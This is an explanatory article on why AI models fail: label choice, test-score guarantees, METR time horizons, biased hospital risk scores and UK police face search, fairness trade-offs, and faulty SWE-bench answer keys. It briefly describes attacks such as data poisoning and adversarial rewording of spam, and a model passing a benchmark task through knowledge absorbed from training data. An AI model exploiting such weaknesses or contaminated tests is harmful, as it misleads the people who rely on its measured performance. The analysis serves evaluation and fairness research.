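# Why AI models are unreliable: faulty data, faulty software, changing conditions and attackers

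## What makes a model reliable, and what can break it

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers fitted to examples. In ordinary software, a programmer writes down the rules, such as charging a fee if a balance falls below zero. Nobody knows how to write such rules for recognising a face or answering a question in English. Developers instead collect examples, choose a general form of calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and run a procedure that adjusts the weights until the calculation reproduces the examples well. Large models have billions of weights. Hospitals, police forces, carmakers and people who talk to chatbots all use programs of this kind. These programs can fail in every way that ordinary software can, and in other ways too. When a model gives a wrong answer, there is often no faulty line of code for an engineer to correct.

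### How training works

To train a junk mail filter, a developer might gather 100,000 messages and have people label each one as junk or genuine. Training adjusts the model to reproduce these labels. For each message, the model computes a probability that it is junk. Its weights start out random, so the first probabilities are worthless. The loss measures how bad they are. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled answer. If the label is "junk" and the model gave junk a probability of 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. If the model gave it 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The loss is much larger for confident mistakes than for hesitant ones.

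For each weight, the procedure calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the average loss over a batch of examples, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the average loss and η sets the size of the step. After thousands or millions of these steps, the developer freezes the weights, and the filter applies the same arithmetic to new messages. A threshold turns each probability into a decision, such as "move anything above 0.95 to the junk folder". Raising the threshold sends fewer genuine messages to the junk folder but lets more junk through.

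Language models are trained the same way, except that in pretraining the label at each point in a text is the next token (a word or part of a word), so nobody has to add labels by hand. A shorter round of fine-tuning on chosen examples or rated answers then shapes how the model responds. In use, the model produces one token, adds it to the text and runs again, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for everything after it.

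The loss measures only how well the model's outputs agree with the labels. If the people who labeled the mail wrongly marked every message from one bank as junk, a filter with a lower loss reproduces their mistake more closely. Training also doesn't directly constrain what the model does with a message unlike all of its examples, so the output for such a message is whatever the fitted numbers happen to produce.

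### Reliable, robust, secure and fair

Much of the vocabulary for judging such systems comes from the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is now revising the guide. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, so the passages on bias may well change more than those on reliability.

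The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (NIST, 2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; and fairness, which includes limiting harmful bias. Validity and reliability are the basis for the others. A system is valid if objective evidence confirms that it meets the requirements for a particular intended use. It is reliable if it does what the task requires, without failing, for a stated period and under stated conditions. The period and conditions must be stated for anyone to be able to check whether the system is reliable.

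Robustness is a model's ability to maintain its performance when circumstances vary, and NIST extends this to uses that nobody anticipated. The usual threat is distribution shift, a difference between the cases developers used to train or test a model and the cases it handles in use. Either the cases or their correct answers may change.

A secure system keeps its data confidential, its workings intact and its service available even when unauthorized people try to interfere. NIST lists adversarial examples (inputs chosen to make a model fail), data poisoning (material planted in training data to change what the model learns) and the theft of models or training data among the common concerns. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans for one guide to cyber incidents that involve AI and possibly another for misuse and malfunction, because a technically secure system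 can still do harm through incorrect outputs.

NIST does not give fairness a single definition in its framework. It ties fairness to equality, equity and the management of harmful bias, and notes that standards of fairness differ between cultures and applications. One part of fairness is easy to test, which is whether a model makes errors more often for some groups than for others. Suppose a model gets 200 of 10,000 test cases wrong, an error rate of 2%. If 300 of the cases come from one group and the model gets 90 of those wrong, the error rate is 30% for that group and about 1.1% for everyone else, a difference the overall rate doesn't show.

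Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life cycle. An amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for systems that the Act lists by field of use, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

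### What a test score guarantees

To estimate how often a model will err, developers keep some labelled examples out of training and count its mistakes on them. The count is only a sample, but a result that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far it can mislead. Let p be the true error rate, p̂ the share of n independent test cases that the model gets wrong, and ε a margin. Then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

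Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, and solving for the margin gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 cases, the margin is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If a model fails on 5% of those cases, its true error rate is between roughly 3.6% and 6.4%, and a tester who always reasons this way will be wrong at most one time in twenty. With 100 cases, the margin is nearly 14 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

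The inequality holds for any model, however it works inside, but its margin is too wide when errors are very rare, and a direct calculation does better. If a model makes no mistakes on 10,000 test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.03%, because a model with that rate has a 5% chance of a perfect score. A service that handles a million cases a day could then fail 300 times a day, even though its model made no mistakes in testing.

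The guarantee holds only under conditions that the score does not show. The test cases must be independent, which 10,000 frames from one hour of driving video are not. They must also come from the same source as the cases in use, because p is the error rate on that source only. NIST therefore asks for test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. The answer key must be correct, or p measures disagreement with the key, a fault found in some well-known benchmarks. The developer must also choose the model before seeing the result. A developer who tries 100 finished models on one test and reports the best can restore the guarantee by requiring it to hold for all 100 at once, which replaces ln 40 with ln 4,000 and widens the margin to about 2 points. No such correction exists for a model that was trained on the test questions.

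The guarantee also assumes that the cases are drawn at random. That assumption fails when a spammer rewrites a message until it passes the filter and then sends that version a million times.

Average-case performance is a model's error rate on ordinary cases, while worst-case performance is its error rate after an attacker has made the most damaging change they can to each case. If x is an input with correct answer y, f(x) is the model's answer, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker can make, the worst-case error is the average, over cases, of the maximum over δ in Δ of 1[f(x + δ) ≠ y], where the bracket equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A spam filter can stop 99% of ordinary spam and still have a worst-case error of 100% on spam, if every message has some rewording that gets through. Random samples of ordinary spam will hardly ever include those rewordings, so testing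 on a larger sample does not help.

Any claim about the worst case depends on what Δ includes. Security researchers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The headings in a draft taxonomy of attacks that NIST (2026) released for comment in November include the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge, and the stage of the system's life at which the attack takes place. The attacker's knowledge matters a great deal, because a sender who sees only whether his mail arrives has to work by trial and error, while one who has a copy of the weights can adapt the calculation used in training to find a small change to the message that would raise the loss.

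When nobody is trying to cause errors, the average may be close to what a user needs. But it weights all errors equally, and a lost job offer is worse than an extra advertisement in the inbox.

### Capability and reliability

Being able to do a task is different from doing it every time, and the research nonprofit METR measures both. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports, for each AI agent (a model equipped with tools that works through a task in many steps), the task length at which METR predicts a 50% success rate and the length at which it predicts an 80% success rate. Task length is the time a human expert takes, which is usually several times longer than the agent's own running time.

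To get these figures, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each of these tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the human time. It runs the agent six times on each task, then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the agent's success from the logarithm of human time. The figures are the human times at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

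GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that relays METR's report on the model. Newer models have much longer horizons, but the gap is not unique to GPT-5, since METR finds very similar trends at the 50% and 80% levels.

That gap is wider than it would be if the agent's risk of failure were constant. Suppose the agent had the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. Its chance of completing a task of length t would be exp(−λt) for some constant λ, and its 80% horizon would be ln 1.25 / ln 2, or about 0.32, times its 50% horizon. For GPT-5, that predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. The measured one is 25 minutes, only 0.18 times the 50% horizon, so GPT-5 failed on short tasks more often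 than a constant risk predicts. On tasks four times as long as the 50% horizon, a logistic curve through GPT-5's two horizons predicts 24% success, while a constant risk predicts 6%.

The most likely reason is that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. METR reports that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A second attempt therefore helps with some tasks but not others, and a user can't tell which from the horizon.

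Many uses need a success rate far higher than 80%. METR publishes no 99% horizons, but GPT-5's would be about two minutes if the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, and about half a minute according to the logistic curve. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. There is also reason to distrust such extrapolations. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs with a more flexible curve, and found that difficulty for the AIs hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls in this range, so a small change in success rates could move it a long way.

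METR warns that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its Time Horizon 1.1 task suite. It added the warning in May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results. Its estimate for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 was already imprecise, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has few very long tasks and that their human times are more often guesses than measurements. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR also needs tasks a model cannot do to estimate that model's horizon, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite.

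METR published a new assessment on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

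Data from inside a company also suggest a gap between tests and use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates also varied with the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI and METR differ in how they choose tasks, estimate human time and judge success, so such data do not prove that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice, though the essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* takes them as proof. Still, METR's own account of its tasks would lead one to expect lower success in real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of ways in which its tasks depart from real work: a program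 can score every one, none involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes.

### Where failure enters

A model can fail because of its data, its software, the conditions in which it is used or an attacker. Training data can cause failures when it has wrong labels or leaves out some groups or situations. Wrong answers in the test data can also make the finished model's score too high.

Even when a model's weights are good, faults in the software that runs it can spoil its output. This software splits text into tokens, carries out the arithmetic on the chips and chooses each next token from the model's probabilities. If a developer tests the model on one version of the software and serves it on another, the test results may not apply to the system people use.

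The conditions in which a model is used can change while its weights and code stay the same. NIST warns that the data behind an AI system can change over time, sometimes significantly and unexpectedly, with effects that are hard to understand. If a hospital starts admitting different patients, or a city loses power, the model's old test score was measured under conditions that no longer hold.

Attackers can exploit all of these sources of failure. They can plant text where a developer will collect training data, tamper with a file the developer will download, or give the finished model an input that no random test would have contained.

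## Unequal errors in a hospital risk score and a police face search

A model learns to predict the labels it is trained on, so a developer who chooses the wrong label can end up with a model that accurately predicts the wrong thing. This happened with a commercial risk score that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the full paper in their university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

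### Predicting bills instead of illness

Hospitals used the score to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals want them to go to the patients who would benefit most. Hospitals cannot observe that benefit in advance, so they assume that the sickest patients would gain the most and try to predict future need. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

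The model's inputs came from one year of a patient's insurance claims. They included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the program automatically. If a patient was above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their primary care doctor to consider enrolling them.

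Outside researchers can rarely see a commercial model's inputs, label and scores together. Obermeyer and colleagues had all three for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, and they linked each score to the patient's medical records. At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The difference in blood sugar control alone (0.6 points of HbA1c, a standard measure) corresponds to a 30% difference in mortality, according to estimates from earlier research.

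The researchers simulated a correction to see how this affected who got places. They compared white patients just above the threshold with Black patients just below it, and swapped a pair whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Among patients who qualified automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure is rough because the simulation treats every chronic condition as equally serious.

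The score predicted its own label, spending, well for both Black and white patients, so a tester who checked only spending would have found almost no racial bias. A score is calibrated if the average outcome among people with the same score matches the prediction, and it is calibrated across groups if this holds for each group separately. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147, compared with $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

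Both findings can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. With the same number of chronic conditions, a Black patient cost $1,801 a year less on average. For example, if each condition added $2,000 a year to a white patient's bills and $1,600 to a Black patient's, a correct forecast of $8,000 would mean four conditions for the white patient and five for the Black patient. A hospital that ranked patients by the forecast would treat the two as equally needy. Better forecasts of spending would not remove the difference. Leaving race out of the inputs did not remove it either, because the difference was in the label, the spending that the model was trained to predict.

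All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, childcare and jobs with inflexible hours, and to how doctors and patients deal with each other. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Those with a Black doctor took up more of the preventive care recommended to them. In Obermeyer's study, spending on Black patients was also lower for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis.

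The researchers then trained three models, changing only the label. They tested the models on a third of the data, which they had held back from training. The table gives the share of each outcome that came from patients in the top 3% of each model's scores, and the share of those patients who were Black.

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
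| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

On the first three measures the models differ by less than five percentage points, so a developer who compared them on accuracy could have justified choosing any of the labels. But the share of Black patients in the group most likely to get help was nearly twice as high with one label as with another.

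The hospital asked doctors for their judgement on patients below the automatic threshold, but the doctors corrected the score only a little. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people in the program. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million commercially insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with equal scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to use the index in a later version, but tested it only on past records, so the result shows that the ranking changed, not whether patients became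 healthier. A count of chronic conditions is also a stand-in for need, though probably a better one than cost. People who seldom see a doctor get fewer diagnoses, so the count may miss some of the illness in the groups with the least access to care.

### The police face search

In face recognition the label is usually not in dispute, since two photographs either show the same person or they don't, but error rates can still differ between groups of people. The UK's Police National Database holds about 19 million police photographs of people in custody, and officers search it about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop camera or a phone. The software, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, scores the picture's similarity to each stored photograph and returns the best matches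 that score above a threshold.

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested this software for the Home Office and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The testers reused photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, film extras and police cadets) from a 2022 test of a different algorithm. They searched for these people in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. In 3,513 searches, the database also held a photograph of the volunteer. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them.

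In another 3,914 searches, the volunteer was not in the database, so anyone the software returned was the wrong person. The false positive rate is the share of these searches that returned at least one person above the threshold. The table shows this rate for each group, and its last row shows the share of correct matches that the software still found.

| Group of the person in the search picture | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
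|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Correct matches found, everyone | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

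At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black women was about a hundred times the rate for white women. At 0.70 it was about five times as high, but the gap in percentage points was nearly six times as wide as at 0.80. A single ratio can therefore make a system look worse at the setting where it makes fewer mistakes for everybody. The hundredfold ratio is also imprecise, because the rate for white women was too close to zero to measure well and the searches for Black women used repeated photographs of about 60 people, so the 95% interval for their 9.9% rate runs from roughly 5% to 15%.

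Young people also had more false matches. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false match in the test, but the software then missed more correct matches. It found 97.9% of Asian volunteers, 91.3% of white volunteers and 86.9% of Black volunteers.

The laboratory did not examine why the rates differed. In a comment article, Kusner and Loftus say that when face software performs poorly on Black faces, its developers probably trained it largely on pictures of white people. That would be a gap in the training data, unlike the health score's faulty label. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with the result at 0.90, where the software recognised Asian volunteers best.

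A false match harms the person whose custody photograph comes up, because that person may become a suspect. They usually belong to the same group as the unknown person in the police's picture, so the harm depends on whom the police search for as well as on the software. The National Physical Laboratory therefore reweighted its results to match police arrest figures. Black women accounted for 1% of arrests in the six groups but 9% of the people whom the software wrongly ranked first at a threshold of 0.70. The shares were 7% and 27% for Asian men, and 69% and 29% for white men.

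Rates in actual use could differ considerably from these. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well lit, while pictures from street cameras often are not. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database. Each extra photograph is another chance for the wrong person to score above the threshold, so at a fixed threshold a larger database can only raise the false positive rate.

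### The argument over the threshold

Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports from internal documents that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the differences between groups, but reversed the order after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey date the reversal to the month after the order, whereas Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a later inspection, dates both the notice to chief constables and the reversal to November 2024.

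The higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. The police council's documents describe this as a significant loss of operational effectiveness. How serious the loss was depends on how many of the lost matches were correct, which the two percentages don't show. On the laboratory's clear photographs, even the strictest threshold kept 92% of correct matches. If the same held for the police searches, most of the lost matches were false. But correct matches score lower on blurred pictures, so a strict threshold could remove many of them. The inspectors found that both false positives and successful matches had fallen.

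The Home Office published the laboratory's report on December 4, 2025. In its summary, it wrote that the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It has refused to disclose the threshold that police use, but it reported in the summary that the detection rate at that threshold is above 99%. In the laboratory's test, the detection rate was that high only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rate for Black women was about 10% or more. Black women therefore probably face this false positive rate in ordinary police searches.

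The Home Office defended the system mainly by saying that people check its results. A trained operator reviews every potential match, an investigating officer reviews it again, and the police are supposed to find other evidence before they act. The Home Office had also bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the search. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reported the supplier's reply that later versions were more accurate and significantly less biased. The police were using version 5.5, and the current version was 5.9.

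The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the problem only the week before. In the office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, concluded that the technology had gone into use "without adequate safeguards in place".

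Evidence from 2026 weakens the case for relying on human checks. The inspectorate reported in November that some investigators acted on a match without corroborating it. Biometric Update reports that about a third of officers did not know that a match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification. Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their searches. According to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, two forces had audited the required number and ten had audited more, while 22 had sent incomplete figures or none. Another seven had no auditor, and at two the auditor had no access to the database.

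Police arrested Alvi Choudhury at home in Southampton for a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes after face recognition software wrongly matched him to camera footage. He says he has never visited Milton Keynes. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) describes the case, and Big Brother Watch, a group that campaigns against surveillance, says police held him for nine hours. One arrest cannot establish that unequal error rates were to blame, and the inspectors could not determine whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Their finding is weak evidence of safety because so few forces keep adequate records.

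The government published its plans for a new law on November 4, 2026, in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition*. It intends to require police forces to show independent evidence that their software does not discriminate by age, sex or race, and to create a regulator with the power to pause deployments, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The replacement algorithm, from the French company Idemia, should reach police in 2027. Big Brother Watch says the police are still using the old one.

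The laboratory's results for the replacement were far better. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* lists 100% of correct matches and no false ones, for every group, over a range of thresholds. But if that test also included only about 60 Black women, a perfect score would still be consistent with up to 5% of Black women being liable to a false match under the test's conditions.

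### Why the measures of fairness conflict

The health score was calibrated across races for cost but not for illness, and a better label largely fixed this. A better matcher may also fix the face search's unequal false positive rates. But for many predictions, no available model can equalize all the usual fairness measures across groups at once, even with correct labels. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) gives the arithmetic reason in one equation.

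Take a group of N people, of whom a share p have the condition that a model is meant to detect. This share is the base rate. The detection rate d is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, so it flags Npd people correctly. Precision v is the share of flagged people who have the condition. If Npd correct flags make up a share v of all flags, the wrong flags number Npd(1 − v)/v. They fall on the N(1 − p) people without the condition. Dividing one by the other gives the false positive rate:

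f = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × d.

Suppose a model has a precision of 80% and a detection rate of 60% in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and the base rate is 50% in the first group and 20% in the second. In the first group, 500 people have the condition and the model flags 300 of them. At 80% precision, it also wrongly flags 75 of the 500 people without the condition, a false positive rate of 15%. In the second group, it flags 120 of the 200 people with the condition and 30 of the 800 without it, a false positive rate of 3.75%. Someone without the condition is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, although a flag is equally likely to be correct in both.

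A developer can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up equal precision or equal detection rates. If the second group's false positive rate rises to 15% while its detection rate stays at 60%, the model wrongly flags 120 people in that group and correctly flags another 120, so its precision for the group drops to 50%. Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 3.75% at the same precision would cut that group's detection rate from 60% to 15%.

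Chouldechova was responding to a public argument about COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, which sold the score, answered that it was calibrated for both races. In ProPublica's data, from Broward County in Florida, the false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. The score missed 28% of Black defendants who reoffended and 48% of white ones. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With these figures, the equation gives a precision of about 62% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so both sides had described the score correctly.

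Different base rates explain only part of the gap. If precision and detection rates were equal across the two groups, their false positive rates would differ by a factor of about 1.6, the ratio of their values of p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate. The actual factor was about 2, partly because COMPAS detected a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that take any value between 0 and 1, with no threshold. They considered three requirements: the score is calibrated in each group, people with the condition have the same average score in both groups, and people without the condition also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

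To prove this, let y be the average score of people with the condition and x the average score of people without it. In a calibrated group, the average of all scores equals the base rate p, so py + (1 − p)x = p, or (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). If two groups have the same x and y but different values of p, the equation can hold for both only when x = 0 and y = 1. Everyone with the condition then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

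### Choosing a measure, or better data

Because the measures conflict, several researchers recommend choosing one based on the harm an error does. Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether the health score was calibrated for illness because the score was meant to direct help to the sickest patients, and a sick patient whose score is too low loses that help. A flag from COMPAS can lead to higher bail or a longer sentence, and the false positive rate measures how often people who would not reoffend are exposed to that harm. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk rating adds a fixed amount to a penalty, the average difference in penalty between groups, among people who do not reoffend, is that amount multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With the Broward County figures, if a high-risk rating added a year in jail, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about eleven weeks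 more on average than white defendants who did not reoffend.

She concludes that where a flag brings a penalty, it can be right to equalise error rates even though a flag will then mean different things for different groups. She also warns that equality between large groups can hide inequality within them. In the face search, for example, the false positive rate for Black people at a threshold of 0.80 was 5.5%, but it was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

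People can also disagree about which outcome is harmful. Essex Police used a different face recognition system to look for wanted people in passing crowds. A Cambridge University test found that it correctly identified Black participants significantly more often than others, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. For police this means fewer misses, but Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the test, thought it warranted further investigation because a Black offender was more likely than others to be caught. A separate test by the National Physical Laboratory found a difference in the same direction between Black and white men, but it was not statistically significant. Anyone who chooses a measure by harm must still decide whose harm counts, and the police chiefs who reversed the higher threshold made that kind of choice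 in private.

The other main reply is to improve the data. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that biased labels can be fixed, and their 84% reduction supports this for the health score. Labels in criminal justice are harder to fix. Records of reoffending depend on whom the police watch and arrest as well as on who commits crimes, so part of the difference between 51% and 39% in Broward County may come from policing. Loftus, Russell and colleagues point out, in a paper that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint, that neither calibration nor equal error rates would stop a model from reproducing bias in the outcomes.

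Some researchers propose building a model of what causes what, then using it to ask whether a prediction would have been different if the person had belonged to another group. This approach addresses the source of a difference as well as its size. But many causal models can fit the same data, so the answer depends on assumptions that the data alone cannot verify.

More informative inputs also make the conflict smaller. In the example with base rates of 50% and 20%, raising precision from 80% to 98% at the same detection rate would lower the false positive rate from 15% to about 1.2% in the first group and from 3.75% to about 0.3% in the second. A face search can come close to this because the right answer already exists when the officer submits the picture. Whether a defendant will reoffend within two years depends partly on later events, which data from before the hearing cannot include.

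## Wrong answer keys in coding and mathematics tests

A wrong label in a test makes a model's score less accurate, though it doesn't affect the model itself the way a wrong label in training data does. Developers use these scores to choose between models and to decide whether one is safe to release. Researchers have known for years that test sets contain such errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They looked for examples where a trained model confidently disagreed with the label, then paid people online to judge them. These people confirmed about half of the suspected errors. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in ImageNet, a collection of photographs long used to compare image models.

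Newer benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with an answer key or a grading program) require a model to write working software or solve a research problem. Their keys are much harder to get right, and recent audits have found far higher error rates in them.

### How a bug fix becomes a test task

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks. AI companies widely used it to report progress in coding. Each task comes from a real bug in a public software project. Someone reports the bug in an "issue", and a programmer then submits a "pull request", a change to the code that usually contains both a fix and new tests to show that the fix works. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to correct the bug without seeing the programmer's fix or the tests.

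A grading program then runs two sets of tests on the model's version. The first set failed on the old code and passed after the programmer's fix. The second set passed before and after the fix, and checks that the model has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if its code passes every test in both sets.

This works well if the tests accept every correct fix and reject every incorrect one, but the programmer wrote them to check one particular fix. Many tests in the original SWE-bench, released in 2023 and drawn from 12 Python projects, rejected good solutions. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of its tasks in 2024, with three engineers on each, and kept the 500 that make up the Verified set.

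The first reviewers missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in about 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

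In about 49 of these, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. One issue was a request to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The programmer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, so a correct solution that gives it any other name fails. In about 26 others, the tests checked for extra features. One pull request had fixed three bugs in a mathematics library, but the task description covered only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven or so had miscellaneous faults.

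### The highest honest score

Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full set. If no honest solution could pass any of them and the other 418 tasks were sound, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best reported score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so less than three points would have been left to gain.

The true ceiling could be higher, because some of the faulty tasks may still be solvable. OpenAI describes them as extremely difficult or impossible, and a model can sometimes guess the name of a missing function from the surrounding code. The ceiling could also be lower, because the audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. Selecting the tasks a model fails is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but it misses most tests that are too lenient, because models pass those and get points they have not earned.

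A score also doesn't show which tasks the model passed. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks and scores 80%. If it failed all 82 faulty tasks, it solved 96% of the sound ones, but if it passed 31 of the faulty tasks, it solved only 88%.

### Test answers in the training data

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them involves Django, a piece of web software, and its tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter may have appeared around Django 4.1 or 4.2. It had apparently learned this from text about later versions of Django, which allowed it to pass an unfair test.

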